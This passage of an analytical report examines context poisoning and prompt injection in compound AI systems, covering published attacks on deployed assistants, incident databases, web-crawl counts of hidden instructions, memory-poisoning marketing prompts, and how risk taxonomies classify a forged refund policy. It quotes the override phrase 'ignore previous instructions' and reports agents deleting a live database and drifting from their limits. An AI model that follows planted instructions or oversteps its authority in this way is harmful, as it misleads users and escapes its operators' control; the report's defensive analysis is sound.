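| Case | What the attacker had to control | Results reported | Known victims | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email from any address | A working attack, no success rate | None, according to Microsoft | Fixed on Microsoft's servers |
| Gemini invitations | An invitation, email or shared document | Recorded demonstrations, no success rates | None reported | Confirmations, link checks and classifiers |
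| MemoryTrap | A package that the user agreed to install | Two example conversations | None reported | Memories removed from the system prompt |
| Cross-app poisoning in ChatGPT | An app that the user had connected | Success on six models, no rates | None reported | Classified as out of scope, with no fix by May 2026 |

Each of these reports shows that planted text could lead to a harmful result in a real product. One working attack is enough to show this. It is also enough to justify a fix, because an attacker who finds the same method can use it repeatedly.

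The reports cannot show how common such failures are, because researchers seldom publish how many attempts failed or how many similar products resisted. Researchers also have reasons to choose striking examples. Nassi and colleagues wrote that they wanted their paper to be a "wake-up call" for the industry, and a window that opens by itself is more alarming than a misquoted refund period. Aim also had a commercial interest, since Ravia's report ends by recommending the company's own protection against the kind of attack it had discovered.

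This selection affects the kind of failure that gets reported as well as the number. All four attacks used planted instructions, although the message in the ChatGPT test also contained a false statement about the user's plans. None of the cases involved an honest mistake in a document or a forgery that only stated a false rule, as in the shop. Such errors can happen without anyone bypassing a safeguard, so security researchers have little reason to look for them, and a company that finds one may just correct the document. Their absence from these reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

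## Counts of failures and attacks in real use

Companies that run compound AI systems record incidents whether or not an attack caused them, so their records include accidents that security researchers seldom look for. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 reports of such incidents and classifies their causes.

Paul and Nandy took 97 of the incidents from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building these systems. The other 53 were anonymised reports from a small number of companies, covering January 2024 to December 2025. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and have either affected users or alerted on-call staff. Paul and Nandy left out cloud outages and other outside failures unless the system's own design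 had made them worse.

### How many of the incidents were context poisoning?

Two researchers classified every incident separately and then merged their labels into 23 failure modes. Their agreement was 0.84 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. If luck would produce 25% agreement, for example, two people who agree on 88% of cases have a kappa of (0.88 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.84. This is high, but the researchers reached it only after two rounds of reconciling their labels, so a newcomer working from the same reports might agree with them less often. Kappa also can't show whether the engineers who wrote the reports had found the right cause.

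Paul and Nandy attribute six incidents (4.0%) to "context poisoning via injection". They attribute more to ordinary problems, with 16 (10.7%) caused by stale indexes and 11 (7.3%) by mismatches between users' questions and the stored documents. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the program that encodes users' questions kept using the old one. Average similarity scores fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of passages, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

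Every document in that index may have been accurate. The search put the wrong ones into the context, and the answers relied on them, so the case counts as context poisoning only under definitions that include accidents. The share of the 150 incidents that counts as context poisoning therefore varies greatly with the definition:

| Failure modes included | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning via injection | 6 | 4.0% |
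| The above, plus safety rules bypassed by manipulating the context | 12 | 8.0% |
| Injection, stale indexes and mismatched documents | 33 | 22.0% |
| All of the above, plus hallucination caused by a noisy context | 51 | 34.0% |

The larger totals include modes that may not be poisoning, because Paul and Nandy name most of them without describing them, and a "noisy" context may be just cluttered. The smallest total is six of 150 incidents, which would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 8% even if those incidents were a random sample of all such incidents. They are not a random sample, because the public reports come mainly from users of LangChain and LlamaIndex.

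Injected context was involved in 4.0% of recorded incidents. This is not a failure rate. Nobody counted the questions that these systems answered without trouble, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often users receive poisoned answers.

### Failures that nobody notices

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong answers that passed all of its health checks. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Poisoned context tends to cause silent failures. For example, the shop's search returns the forged refund policy at normal speed and without an error message.

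Both figures probably understate the problem. A failure that nobody noticed has no documented cause, so it could not have entered the collection. The average delay therefore covers only failures that someone eventually found.

Paul and Nandy also tested remedies on a system with six components, in which GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. They introduced one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy. A circuit breaker, which stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds, cut the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Isolation, which gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits, reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%. Quality gates, which check the material passing between components, caught 73% of silent failures.

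These remedies suit broken components better than planted text. One quality gate checked that the retrieved passages were similar enough to the question, and another checked that the answer agreed with the passages. The forged refund policy would probably pass both, because it is about refunds and the model's answer would repeat it accurately. A circuit breaker would have no errors to react to. Paul and Nandy report one result for each remedy, with no separate results for injected context.

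The tests covered only one system and two small models. Three or more remedies together cut the average recovery time from 28.7 minutes to 8.4, compared with unstructured monitoring alone. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this is a naive baseline, since many teams already retry failed calls automatically. The undefended test system also recovered much faster than the real ones, in about half an hour, which makes it a poor model of silent failures if staff need four days just to notice them.

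The better-known *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts failures in more than 1,600 records of seven multi-agent frameworks running benchmark tasks. It identifies 14 failure modes, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Human annotators agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.88), but a model assigned most of the labels, and its agreement with the humans was lower (0.77). A false statement passed from one agent to another could count as either misalignment or a verification failure, so the categories do not isolate context poisoning. The total number of benchmark runs is known, so failure rates can be calculated, but they may differ from those in ordinary work.

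### What researchers demonstrate and what causes harm

Public catalogues of agent incidents include both attacks that researchers demonstrated and events that caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Five of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. The registry lists EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

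Such totals depend on who publishes reports. Among the registry's 336 records of generative AI systems that took an action themselves, 75 came mainly from one website, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Without them, the share of incidents involving harm would have been 31% instead of 24%, even though the harm to users would have been the same. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their counts are not estimates of how common incidents are.

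The causes also differ between demonstrations and real harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classifies 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them on shipped products, and 76 of those 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in real use. Only two of those 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

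Models assigned the labels, and one researcher checked a sample of 30. A model then relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and for 66 of them (92%) it gave the same answer about whether there was an attacker. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.68, because two labellers who both find few attackers will often agree by luck.

In most of the 62 incidents without an attacker, an agent acted on the wrong target or had more authority than it should have had, as when a coding agent deleted a live database. The 62 can't be read as a count of accidental context poisoning, because the classification gives each incident a single root cause and corrupted context is not among the options. The examples include the OpenClaw inbox incident, in which the assistant lost its user's instruction during compaction. Other incidents may have begun with a bad note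 or an outdated file that nobody reported.

Visibility probably explains part of the contrast. Data loss was the most common harm in real use (32 of 72 incidents), and people notice when a database disappears. They are less likely to notice that an assistant recommended the wrong supplier because of a sentence in an email. Even a company that finds such a case has no standard to follow for reporting security incidents involving AI agents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026).

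### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence of attempts to poison assistants' memories comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all designed to make an assistant remember the company favourably. Many were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

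All the companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website. The attempts match MITRE's definition of memory poisoning, although the people who made them may have thought of them as a form of search engine optimisation.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure whether any user received a biased recommendation. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several of the earlier behaviours in Copilot. It counted distinct prompts rather than clicks or saved memories, so a single prompt could have reached nobody or many thousands of people. Microsoft suggests that the technique is "already widespread", but it does not say how many emails or links its researchers reviewed. The search would also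 have missed buttons that people came across only on websites.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

One measurement does have a denominator. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then reviewed the matches. More than half turned out to be harmless, for example because they came from articles about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages:

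9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million.

The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and site owners had written about 80% of the instructions, many of them defensive. The team added 3,312 cases from two other search services. In the combined set, the largest group, about 8,900 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, often by asking for nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 were meant to extract data, the goal of many published demonstrations.

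These instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was invisible to human readers. Some models missed the instruction only because the page was too long for them to process. The test covered only summaries, so it does not show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

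The team describes the instructions as durable because 93% of the archived pages already contained them three months earlier, and 66% a year earlier. But this method includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it misses any that had lost theirs by then. When the team rechecked the instructions embedded in visible parts of a page's code in January 2026, 34% were gone, in some cases because the page was a job advertisement or other listing that had closed.

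Eight per million is a lower bound for explicit commands in known wording. It does not cover false statements such as a forged refund policy, which contains none of the phrases on the list. Common Crawl also leaves out email, most social media and companies' internal documents, where an attacker may have a better chance of reaching a particular assistant.

Google ran a similar search in 2026 and found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It saw no significant number of advanced attacks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers.

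Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports attempts with more serious aims, including a fraudulent advertisement with hidden text that told an AI reviewer to approve it. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, found 22 techniques for constructing or hiding instructions on live web pages. In a heading, it calls the advertisement the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad reviewer, but it acknowledges below the heading that nobody has confirmed such an attack succeeding against a reviewer in use.

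### Why high success rates can coexist with few recorded attacks

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues contains only two harmful prompt injections from real use, although planted documents often mislead models in more than half of laboratory trials. These findings are compatible because laboratory trials start with the planted text already in place. A real attack is recorded only if someone attempts it, the text reaches a model at the right moment, the model acts on it, and a person notices, traces and reports the result.

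Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts, 5% of the planted texts reach a model that is answering a relevant question, and the model believes 60% of those. That gives 300 successful attacks. If victims notice one in ten, trace half of those to the planted text and publish a fifth of the cases they trace, the public record will contain three:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 3.

These figures are invented. 100 attempts with the same success rate and perfect reporting would also produce three records, so the number of recorded attacks can't be used to distinguish a rare problem from a common one that people seldom detect.

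Real attempts may also succeed less often than laboratory ones. Most instructions on the web address any AI system that visits, whereas benchmark texts usually target a known question. Newer models may resist attacks that worked when researchers published them. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 43 cases involving untrusted instructions, the harm recurred in 28% of sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 7% with GPT-5.6-luna and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the rebuilt cases lacked a product feature that the original attack needed, so these figures may be too low.

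Google suggests that criminals have had little reason to use indirect prompt injection because it seemed difficult and AI systems were too unreliable to carry out harmful actions. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. If so, a low count from 2025 is a poor guide to later years, even if it was accurate.

A company could measure its own rate of corrupted context by drawing a random sample of answers and comparing the text behind each one with the official source. If the shop checked 300 randomly chosen refund decisions and found no corrupted context, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. This would cover accidental errors as well as attacks, whether or not a customer complained. None of the counts above comes from a sample like this.

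## Where risk taxonomies place context poisoning

Few companies have measured how often their AI systems act on corrupted text, so they may have to decide what to test for by consulting a taxonomy, in which experts sort risks into categories. The category can affect who handles a risk and how they test for it. Paul and Nandy's study of 150 incidents, for instance, puts injected context under retrieval, which suggests that the team running the search engine should deal with it. Putting it under memory, or under communication between agents, would suggest a different team and different tests.

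Taxonomies record expert judgement, so it matters what material the experts used and whether other people would apply their categories in the same way.

### How the experts built their lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the broadest list. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, most of which were found through a systematic search and expert recommendations. Only about five of the frameworks (7%) included multi-agent risks. That figure measures how often frameworks list these risks, so it does not show that such failures are rare. The team excluded frameworks that covered a single type of risk or a very specific tool, so some specialised work on agents may be missing. Nobody has formally tested whether outside users can apply the repository's categories consistently.

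In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) built a catalogue from 43 publications on RAG security and wrote fixed rules for linking its entries. For example, they link an attack to an entry point only if at least one publication documents that route. The rules always produce the same links from the same extracted facts, but one person extracted the facts, and the team did not measure whether a second person would have extracted the same ones. The catalogue also reflects what researchers have chosen to attack, since 31 of the publications are about attacks and 9 about defences.

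*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, for organisations that have to approve many different agents. Each risk in its draft register is supported by a real example or an academic study. Khoo, Foo and Lee work through two hypothetical systems but have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

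The other three lists rely more on their authors' own experience or reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and Lakera, chose categories to suit companies that deploy agents on a large scale. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and Cisco's own security testing. It also compares Cisco's framework with four alternatives on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework got a "Yes" on all seven, and none of the others got more than one. Cisco sells AI security products, so an outside comparison would carry more weight.

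*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, identified 17 risks from existing literature and two imagined scenarios. In one scenario, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid, and in the other they handle welfare claims. Such scenarios can reveal risks that aren't yet in any incident database, but they don't show how likely those risks are.

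### Sorting by component

Engineers often want to know which part of a system to fix, so Ghosh and colleagues arrange risks in a table with columns for tools, the model, memory and storage, and the system as a whole. The rows are for low, medium and high impact.

The forged refund policy fits several entries in this table. The file in the document store is a "vector DB" risk, rated high impact. The assistant's false note is memory poisoning, rated medium. The sub-agent's false report might count as "agent communication poisoning", also rated high. Problems with how a model uses retrieved text are rated low. The shop loses the same amount of money whichever label it chooses, so these ratings cannot be used to rank the forgery against other risks.

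The low-impact entry for retrieved text covers attribution, relevance, completeness and grounding (whether the answer follows from the sources). The assistant's answer about the 90-day period would do well on most of these because it is relevant, can cite a document and follows from that document. Only a completeness check might reveal the problem, if the search had left out the genuine policy.

The paper also uses its labels inconsistently. Ghosh and colleagues tested the research assistant AI-Q by inserting false medical and financial claims into search results, and classified these tests as "Memory Poisoning". Going by the columns of their own table, the tests would fit at least as well under vector database risks or problems with retrieved text. The results would mislead anyone who used them to judge the safety of AI-Q's long-term memory.

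Khoo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating memory and the knowledge base as one component. Their entry for poisoned memory covers malicious, misleading or corrupted information, whether it got there "intentionally or inadvertently", so it includes the forged policy, the assistant's note and an employee's typing error. Most of the security catalogues discussed earlier, including MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents, cover poisoning only when an attacker causes it.

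The Singapore register covers text from the web separately, under the capability to search the internet, with one entry for prompt injection by malicious websites and another for unreliable information. If the forger had put the 90-day policy on a web page instead of in the shop's files, the model could have read the same words, but the risk would have a different number and different recommended controls.

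This division can affect which risks an organisation addresses. Under the Singapore framework, an organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then concentrates on those that reach its chosen thresholds. Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this with a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. Of 38 applicable risks, ten remain after the ratings. These include malicious websites and unreliable information, but not poisoned memory or cascading errors between agents. That may be right for this agent. But in a system where false web content is dangerous mainly because the agent saves it and passes it on, rating each stage separately could lead the organisation to overlook the later stages.

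The RAG catalogue has a similar gap. Nouyep and colleagues list 41 risks and provide a procedure for removing those that cannot apply to a given system. Suppose the shop's assistant handles only text, does not index its documents as a graph, is open to the public and has a memory. The procedure removes one risk specific to graphs and four specific to images and other media, which leaves 36. If the shop then adds an orchestrator and sub-agents and declares the assistant agentic, the procedure adds orchestration as a sixth possible entry point for attacks. The list still has 36 risks, because the catalogue contains no attack on orchestration.

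Nouyep and colleagues included the empty category so that others could fill it, and they acknowledge that the catalogue does not represent combinations of attacks. They also found no mitigation for conflicts between retrieved documents, which they attribute to a lack of contradiction detection. However, ReliabilityRAG, the defence by Shen and colleagues, looks for contradictions between the answers that different documents support, so this gap may be more in the catalogue than in the research.

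### Sorting by attack technique

Security testers need to know what an attacker might do. The first version of Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. Material relevant to context poisoning appears under five of the objectives:

- goal hijacking, which includes indirect prompt injection;
- communication compromise, which includes attacks on the boundaries of a context or session;
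- persistence, which includes planting false memories;
- feedback loop manipulation, which includes poisoning a knowledge base;
- sabotage, which includes corrupting memory and abusing data sources.

A red team could use this level of detail to plan separate tests. It is less useful to an investigator, who may know what happened but not what the attacker wanted. Whoever forged the refund policy might have been a customer seeking money, a competitor trying to harm the shop, or an employee with a grudge. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique can serve several objectives, although their framework assigns each technique to only one.

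They also place knowledge base poisoning under training data poisoning, although staff can remove a forged file from a document store without retraining a model.

Technique 7.3 is "Token Source Manipulation" in the report's main text but "Data Source Abuse and Manipulation" in its appendix. This may be only an editing error, but two analysts who relied on different pages could classify the same incident differently.

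Cisco announced a second version of its taxonomy nine months after the first. The new version merged prompt injection with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that researchers would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest cases, and that forcing detection software to separate such similar categories made its labels less reliable. The combined category keeps the differences at a lower level of the taxonomy.

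The revision also added a category for agents that go wrong without an identifiable outside instruction. One form is "goal drift", in which an agent replaces its assigned goal or gradually abandons its limits. If a poisoned document or tool response caused the change, Cisco classifies it as goal hijacking instead. The company argues that the two need different controls.

Gemini's imaginary goals in the Pokémon game fit the description of goal drift fairly well. The forged refund policy fits neither category, because the assistant's goal throughout is to apply the shop's refund rule, and it is only mistaken about what that rule is.

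The boundary also depends on how much evidence survives. For example, an assistant reads an email telling it to approve every refund and saves this as a note. Someone deletes the email, and a month later the assistant starts approving every refund. An investigator might record this attack as goal drift, because the incomplete logs show "no identifiable external instruction".

### Sorting by harm

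Managers comparing a wrong refund with a leaked customer file may care more about consequences than components. The MIT repository has a classification for this purpose, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The forged policy could fall under false or misleading information, security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness or multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures. Slattery and colleagues say a risk can span several domains, so these labels are compatible.

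However, only the first of the four is clearly a kind of harm. A security vulnerability is a weakness that may lead to harm, and an interaction between agents is one way harm can arise. Using the classification to compare consequences would therefore mix effects with causes. The most natural label, false or misleading information, also groups the forgery with ordinary hallucinations. Both may give a customer a wrong answer, but removing a forged file will not stop a model from inventing facts.

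The repository also has a separate classification of causes. It asks whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. These questions separate cases that the harm label combines:

| How the false refund period arose | Cause | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster forged the policy | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
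| An employee mistyped the genuine policy | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |
| The assistant misread the policy and saved the mistake | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |

The table assumes that the shop's assistant was already in use. It is harder to fill in when several causes combine. In the original example, a person forged the file, a sub-agent failed to mention its odd features, and an orchestrator relied on the report. Slattery and colleagues provide an "Other" option for harm arising from interaction between people and AI, but they also use it when the cause is ambiguous or unspecified. They note that the repository does not record interactions between risks.

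Nouyep and colleagues use a more traditional security classification, which sorts harm into loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The forged policy damages integrity because it makes information wrong, as would a forged drug dose in a hospital's files. The label helps a security team choose controls, but a manager also needs to know the practical consequences to decide which problem is more urgent.

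### Sorting by interaction

Among these schemes, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* comes closest to naming a compositional risk. Its ninth risk, "Lack of System-Level Safety", arises when safe agents form an unsafe system, which Darius and colleagues later call "unsafe combinations of safe components". Spera proved that such combinations are possible under certain rules. Darius and colleagues cite experiments as evidence, in which the behaviour of a group of models could not be predicted by adding up the results for each model.

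They also cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguishes two ways in which safe components can produce unsafe behaviour. The components may interact in a way that nobody anticipated, or something unexpected may happen along a known connection. The attack on ChatGPT apps, in which a tourist app changed the city in a hotel search, is closer to the first. The refund policy is an example of the second, because the designers meant the sub-agent to report to the orchestrator but did not expect a well-formed report to contain a forged rule.

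Another entry, "Initial Signal Propagation", covers systems that reinforce and spread early decisions that may be wrong, which describes the shop's second refund quite well. In the imagined welfare office, one agent marks a citizen as high-risk, and other departments receive the label and treat it as fact. The extra checks that follow change how the citizen behaves, and the system may interpret this change as confirmation. The refund case is simpler because the second refund does not make the 90-day rule seem more credible, unless the assistant also learns from its past decisions.

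There are two reasons not to apply this taxonomy directly to context poisoning. First, Darius and colleagues are concerned with damage to a whole system or to society, and a few unjustified refunds would hardly reach that scale. Second, they define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. The refund failure arises from how the components interact, but an engineer with complete logs could explain it step by step.

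Darius and colleagues put the lack of system-level safety in a group that they compare to "meta-risks", which turn simpler risks into larger ones but do not cause harm by themselves. On this view, many kinds of risk can combine, including forged documents, hallucinations and software faults. It would then make more sense to record whether an incident involved a combination than to list combinations as a separate risk.

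The NVIDIA and Lakera framework takes a similar approach, called compositional risk assessment. Ghosh and colleagues treat a system's risk as composed of the risks of its components, and allow for effects that grow as they spread. They describe three ways a system can be more dangerous than its model. Combining the model with tools, memory or other agents can create a new risk. A risk the model already had can have wider effects. And behaviour that was harmless in isolation, such as a small mistake, can become harmful because something else acts on it.

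To test this, they represent a system as a graph whose nodes are models, tools, memories and people, and whose edges show what passes between them. Testers insert an attack at one edge and measure its effect at several later nodes. This shows where the attack gets stronger or weaker, whereas testing only the final answer would show just whether it succeeded. In AI-Q, attacks inserted into search results became weaker as the report progressed. Combining components can therefore reduce a risk, which a category called "cascading failures" would tend to hide.

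Other frameworks consider combinations of capabilities last. Khoo and colleagues' register has an entry for errors that spread between agents, but they treat risks from combining two or more capabilities as a common kind of residual risk, meaning risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. They ask organisations to assess this risk and reduce it if it is unacceptable. Because it has no entry in the register, a developer who works through the entries one at a time might miss it.

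### The refund policy under each scheme

| Scheme | Likely labels for the forged file and the saved note | What the labels make clear | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Vector database risk; memory poisoning; agent communication poisoning | The affected component | That one file caused all three problems |
| Khoo and colleagues | Poisoned memory; cascading errors | The component, and that accidents count | The order in which the parts relied on one another |
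| Chang and colleagues | Knowledge base poisoning; corruption of memory | What an attacker could do | Accidents, and cases where nobody knows the motive |
| Cisco, new agent categories | Neither goal hijacking nor goal drift | Whether something outside the agent redirected it | False facts that leave the goal unchanged |
| Slattery and colleagues | False information; security vulnerability; multi-agent risk | Who caused it, and whether they meant to | How the risks are connected |
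| Nouyep and colleagues | Corpus poisoning through document ingestion, with loss of integrity | The entry point, the weakness and possible controls | The sub-agent's report and the decision to pay |
| Darius and colleagues | Initial signal propagation; lack of system-level safety | That an early error spread through the system | The file, the forger and the component to repair |

These labels describe different aspects of the same event, so none is clearly wrong, and most of the schemes need more than one label to describe it. This becomes a problem when someone counts each label as a separate event or compares totals from companies that use different schemes.

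### The case for a separate category

Supporters of a separate category for compositional failures can argue that it would direct attention to the path the text takes through a system. In Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant, a summariser gave a web page's text more authority, which made the attack persist. Calling the attack "prompt injection" describes the web page but leaves out the summariser.

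Such failures can also require different tests. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, Opus 5 almost always resisted a set of combined forgeries when it read the files itself, but often accepted them when it relied on a weaker sub-agent. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the number of false memories the same model saved depended on the software around it. In both cases, a safety score for the model alone would have been a poor measure of the product's safety.

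Some useful controls also apply to the connections between components. Examples from earlier experiments include checking figures after each handover, giving the final agent the original passage, and keeping a user's rules out of the text that a summariser rewrites. Readers of a taxonomy that covers only models, stores and tools might overlook these controls. They might also be nobody's responsibility, because the team running the search engine and the team running the payment system could each assume the other had checked the text.

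Finally, a category can remind companies to test for a risk. Slattery and colleagues found that frameworks covered an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains. If companies use taxonomies as checklists, they may well not test for the risks that those taxonomies leave out.

### The case against

The new category would overlap heavily with prompt injection. All four attacks on deployed products described earlier used planted instructions, and a defence that reliably stopped models from following them would have blocked much of the harm. Defenders might gain more from working on that shared weakness than from giving its consequences another name. This argument is weaker for false statements, which contain no instruction to block.

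Engineers can also often trace a fault to one component. Those failures disappeared when Wang and Mannby used a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, so most engineers would call the original problem a poor choice of sub-agent. Testing the weak sub-agent alone would not have predicted how many of its errors the orchestrator would catch, but it might still have led a company to reject the sub-agent.

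Whether a failure counts as "compositional" also depends partly on which tests people have run. If testers check only whether a retriever returns relevant documents, a failure caused by a forged policy seems to come from how the components combine. If they later test whether the retriever prefers approved documents, the same failure counts as a fault in the retriever, even though the system has not changed. An incident database could therefore show a fall in compositional failures simply because component tests had improved.

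Double counting would also get worse. Under the Singapore register, the shop's forgery could already count as poisoned memory, as cascading errors and perhaps as an unauthorised transaction. A fourth entry for compositional failure would count the same forgery again. Cisco's experience with prompt injection and jailbreaks suggests that people may struggle to apply two categories that overlap this much.

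The arguments for a separate category best support testing whole systems and checking handovers between components. A company can do both without classifying an incident as compositional rather than, say, memory poisoning. The objections mostly apply to taxonomies that allow only one label per incident, and are much weaker if a taxonomy records the path alongside the label.

### Recording origin, path and harm separately

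Several of the schemes split a risk into parts. Khoo and colleagues record the element of the system involved, the way it failed and the resulting hazard. Nouyep and colleagues list the entry point, attack, weakness, risk and impact separately. Neither scheme records the sequence of components that the corrupted text passed through. The NVIDIA and Lakera test method comes closest, specifying one place where an attack enters and several where testers measure its effect.

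A simple compromise would be to record where the corruption came from, which path it took and what harm it did. The table below applies this to cases from earlier in the report.

| Case | Origin | Path | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged refund policy | Outsider, deliberate | Document store → sub-agent → orchestrator → memory → later session | Unjustified refunds |
| Typing error in the genuine policy | Employee, accidental | The same | Unjustified refunds |
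| Gemini's imaginary goals | The model, accidental | Model → goals and summary → the same model | Wasted effort |
| Email that makes an assistant send out a private thread | Outsider, deliberate | Email → assistant | Stolen data |
| Tourist app that changes a hotel search | App developer, deliberate | App → shared conversation → hotel app | Search in the wrong city |
| Inbox rule that disappears from a summary | Summariser, accidental | User's instruction → summary → agent | Deleted emails |

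The format works well for most of these cases. The forged policy and the typing error differ only in origin, so a security team can count the attacks while an engineer looks for controls that would stop both. The stolen thread has a short path and no lasting effect on the assistant. People can include it in a count or leave it out, depending on whether they think context poisoning must persist, without relabelling the incident.

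The lost inbox rule is harder to record because the summariser removed a true instruction and passed on no corrupted text. The record would need to show whether each step added, changed or omitted something. It would also need to allow "unknown", since the log of the shop's second refund contains the false note but not the forged file behind it. Forcing an investigator to choose between an attack and an accident would make the data look more complete than it is.

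A more serious weakness is that the three fields do not show whether a risk is compositional. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, the combined forgeries misled Opus 5 once when it read the files itself and 75 times when it delegated the reading. A false correction notice with no warning signs misled it 175 times when it read the files and 173 times when it delegated. In the delegated runs, both kinds of forgery had the same origin, took the same path from file to sub-agent to orchestrator, and led to the same kind of wrong answer. Yet delegation caused nearly all the failures from the combined forgeries and made almost no difference to those from the false notice.

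The record therefore needs a fourth field that states whether the failure also occurs when each component is tested alone. For an incident in real use, an investigator could rerun the relevant step and give the orchestrator the original file. If nobody has done this, the entry would be "Not tested". The field would also list which tests were run, so that old records keep their meaning if component testing later improves.

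Double counting would be easier to avoid, but it wouldn't disappear automatically. The shop issued two refunds because of one forged file. An accountant might count two losses, while a security team might count one attack. If both records carry the same identifier for their origin, either total can be calculated. With category labels alone, nobody could tell whether "corpus poisoning" and "memory poisoning" were two attacks or two stages of one.

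No study has tested whether people would fill in these fields consistently. An approach developed by Cisco might help. It uses a detailed specification for each category, with examples of what does and doesn't belong, and a language model applies the whole specification to each case. Cisco argues that no human can keep that much detail in mind. The model could still make the same mistake consistently, so people would need to check a sample of its labels against the original logs.

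### What EU law requires

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found that no EU instrument required a risk taxonomy for compound AI systems. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act does require a risk management system for high-risk AI, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act leaves developers to choose how they classify the risks they find. Khoo and colleagues object that the Act sets out principles without examining specific technical measures for identifying and managing risks.

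Article 15 mentions attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A forged refund policy might qualify as such an input, but an employee's typing error would not, because nobody designed it to mislead. The article does not name corrupted memories or reports from agents. The shop's assistant would probably not be high-risk under the Act anyway, since the high-risk uses are in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

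Companies can fill the gap with a voluntary scheme. Chang and colleagues suggest that Cisco's framework could help developers document risks under Article 9 and identify security requirements under Article 15. They also suggest using it to classify incidents under NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security. These are Cisco's own proposals, and Chang and colleagues tell users to assess for themselves whether they comply with the law.

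Without a common scheme, two companies could keep careful incident records that can't be combined. One might report a forged policy as poisoned memory and the other as a loss of data integrity. An authority that received both reports would need to know the path the text took through each system, as well as the label, to recognise that the same thing had happened twice.
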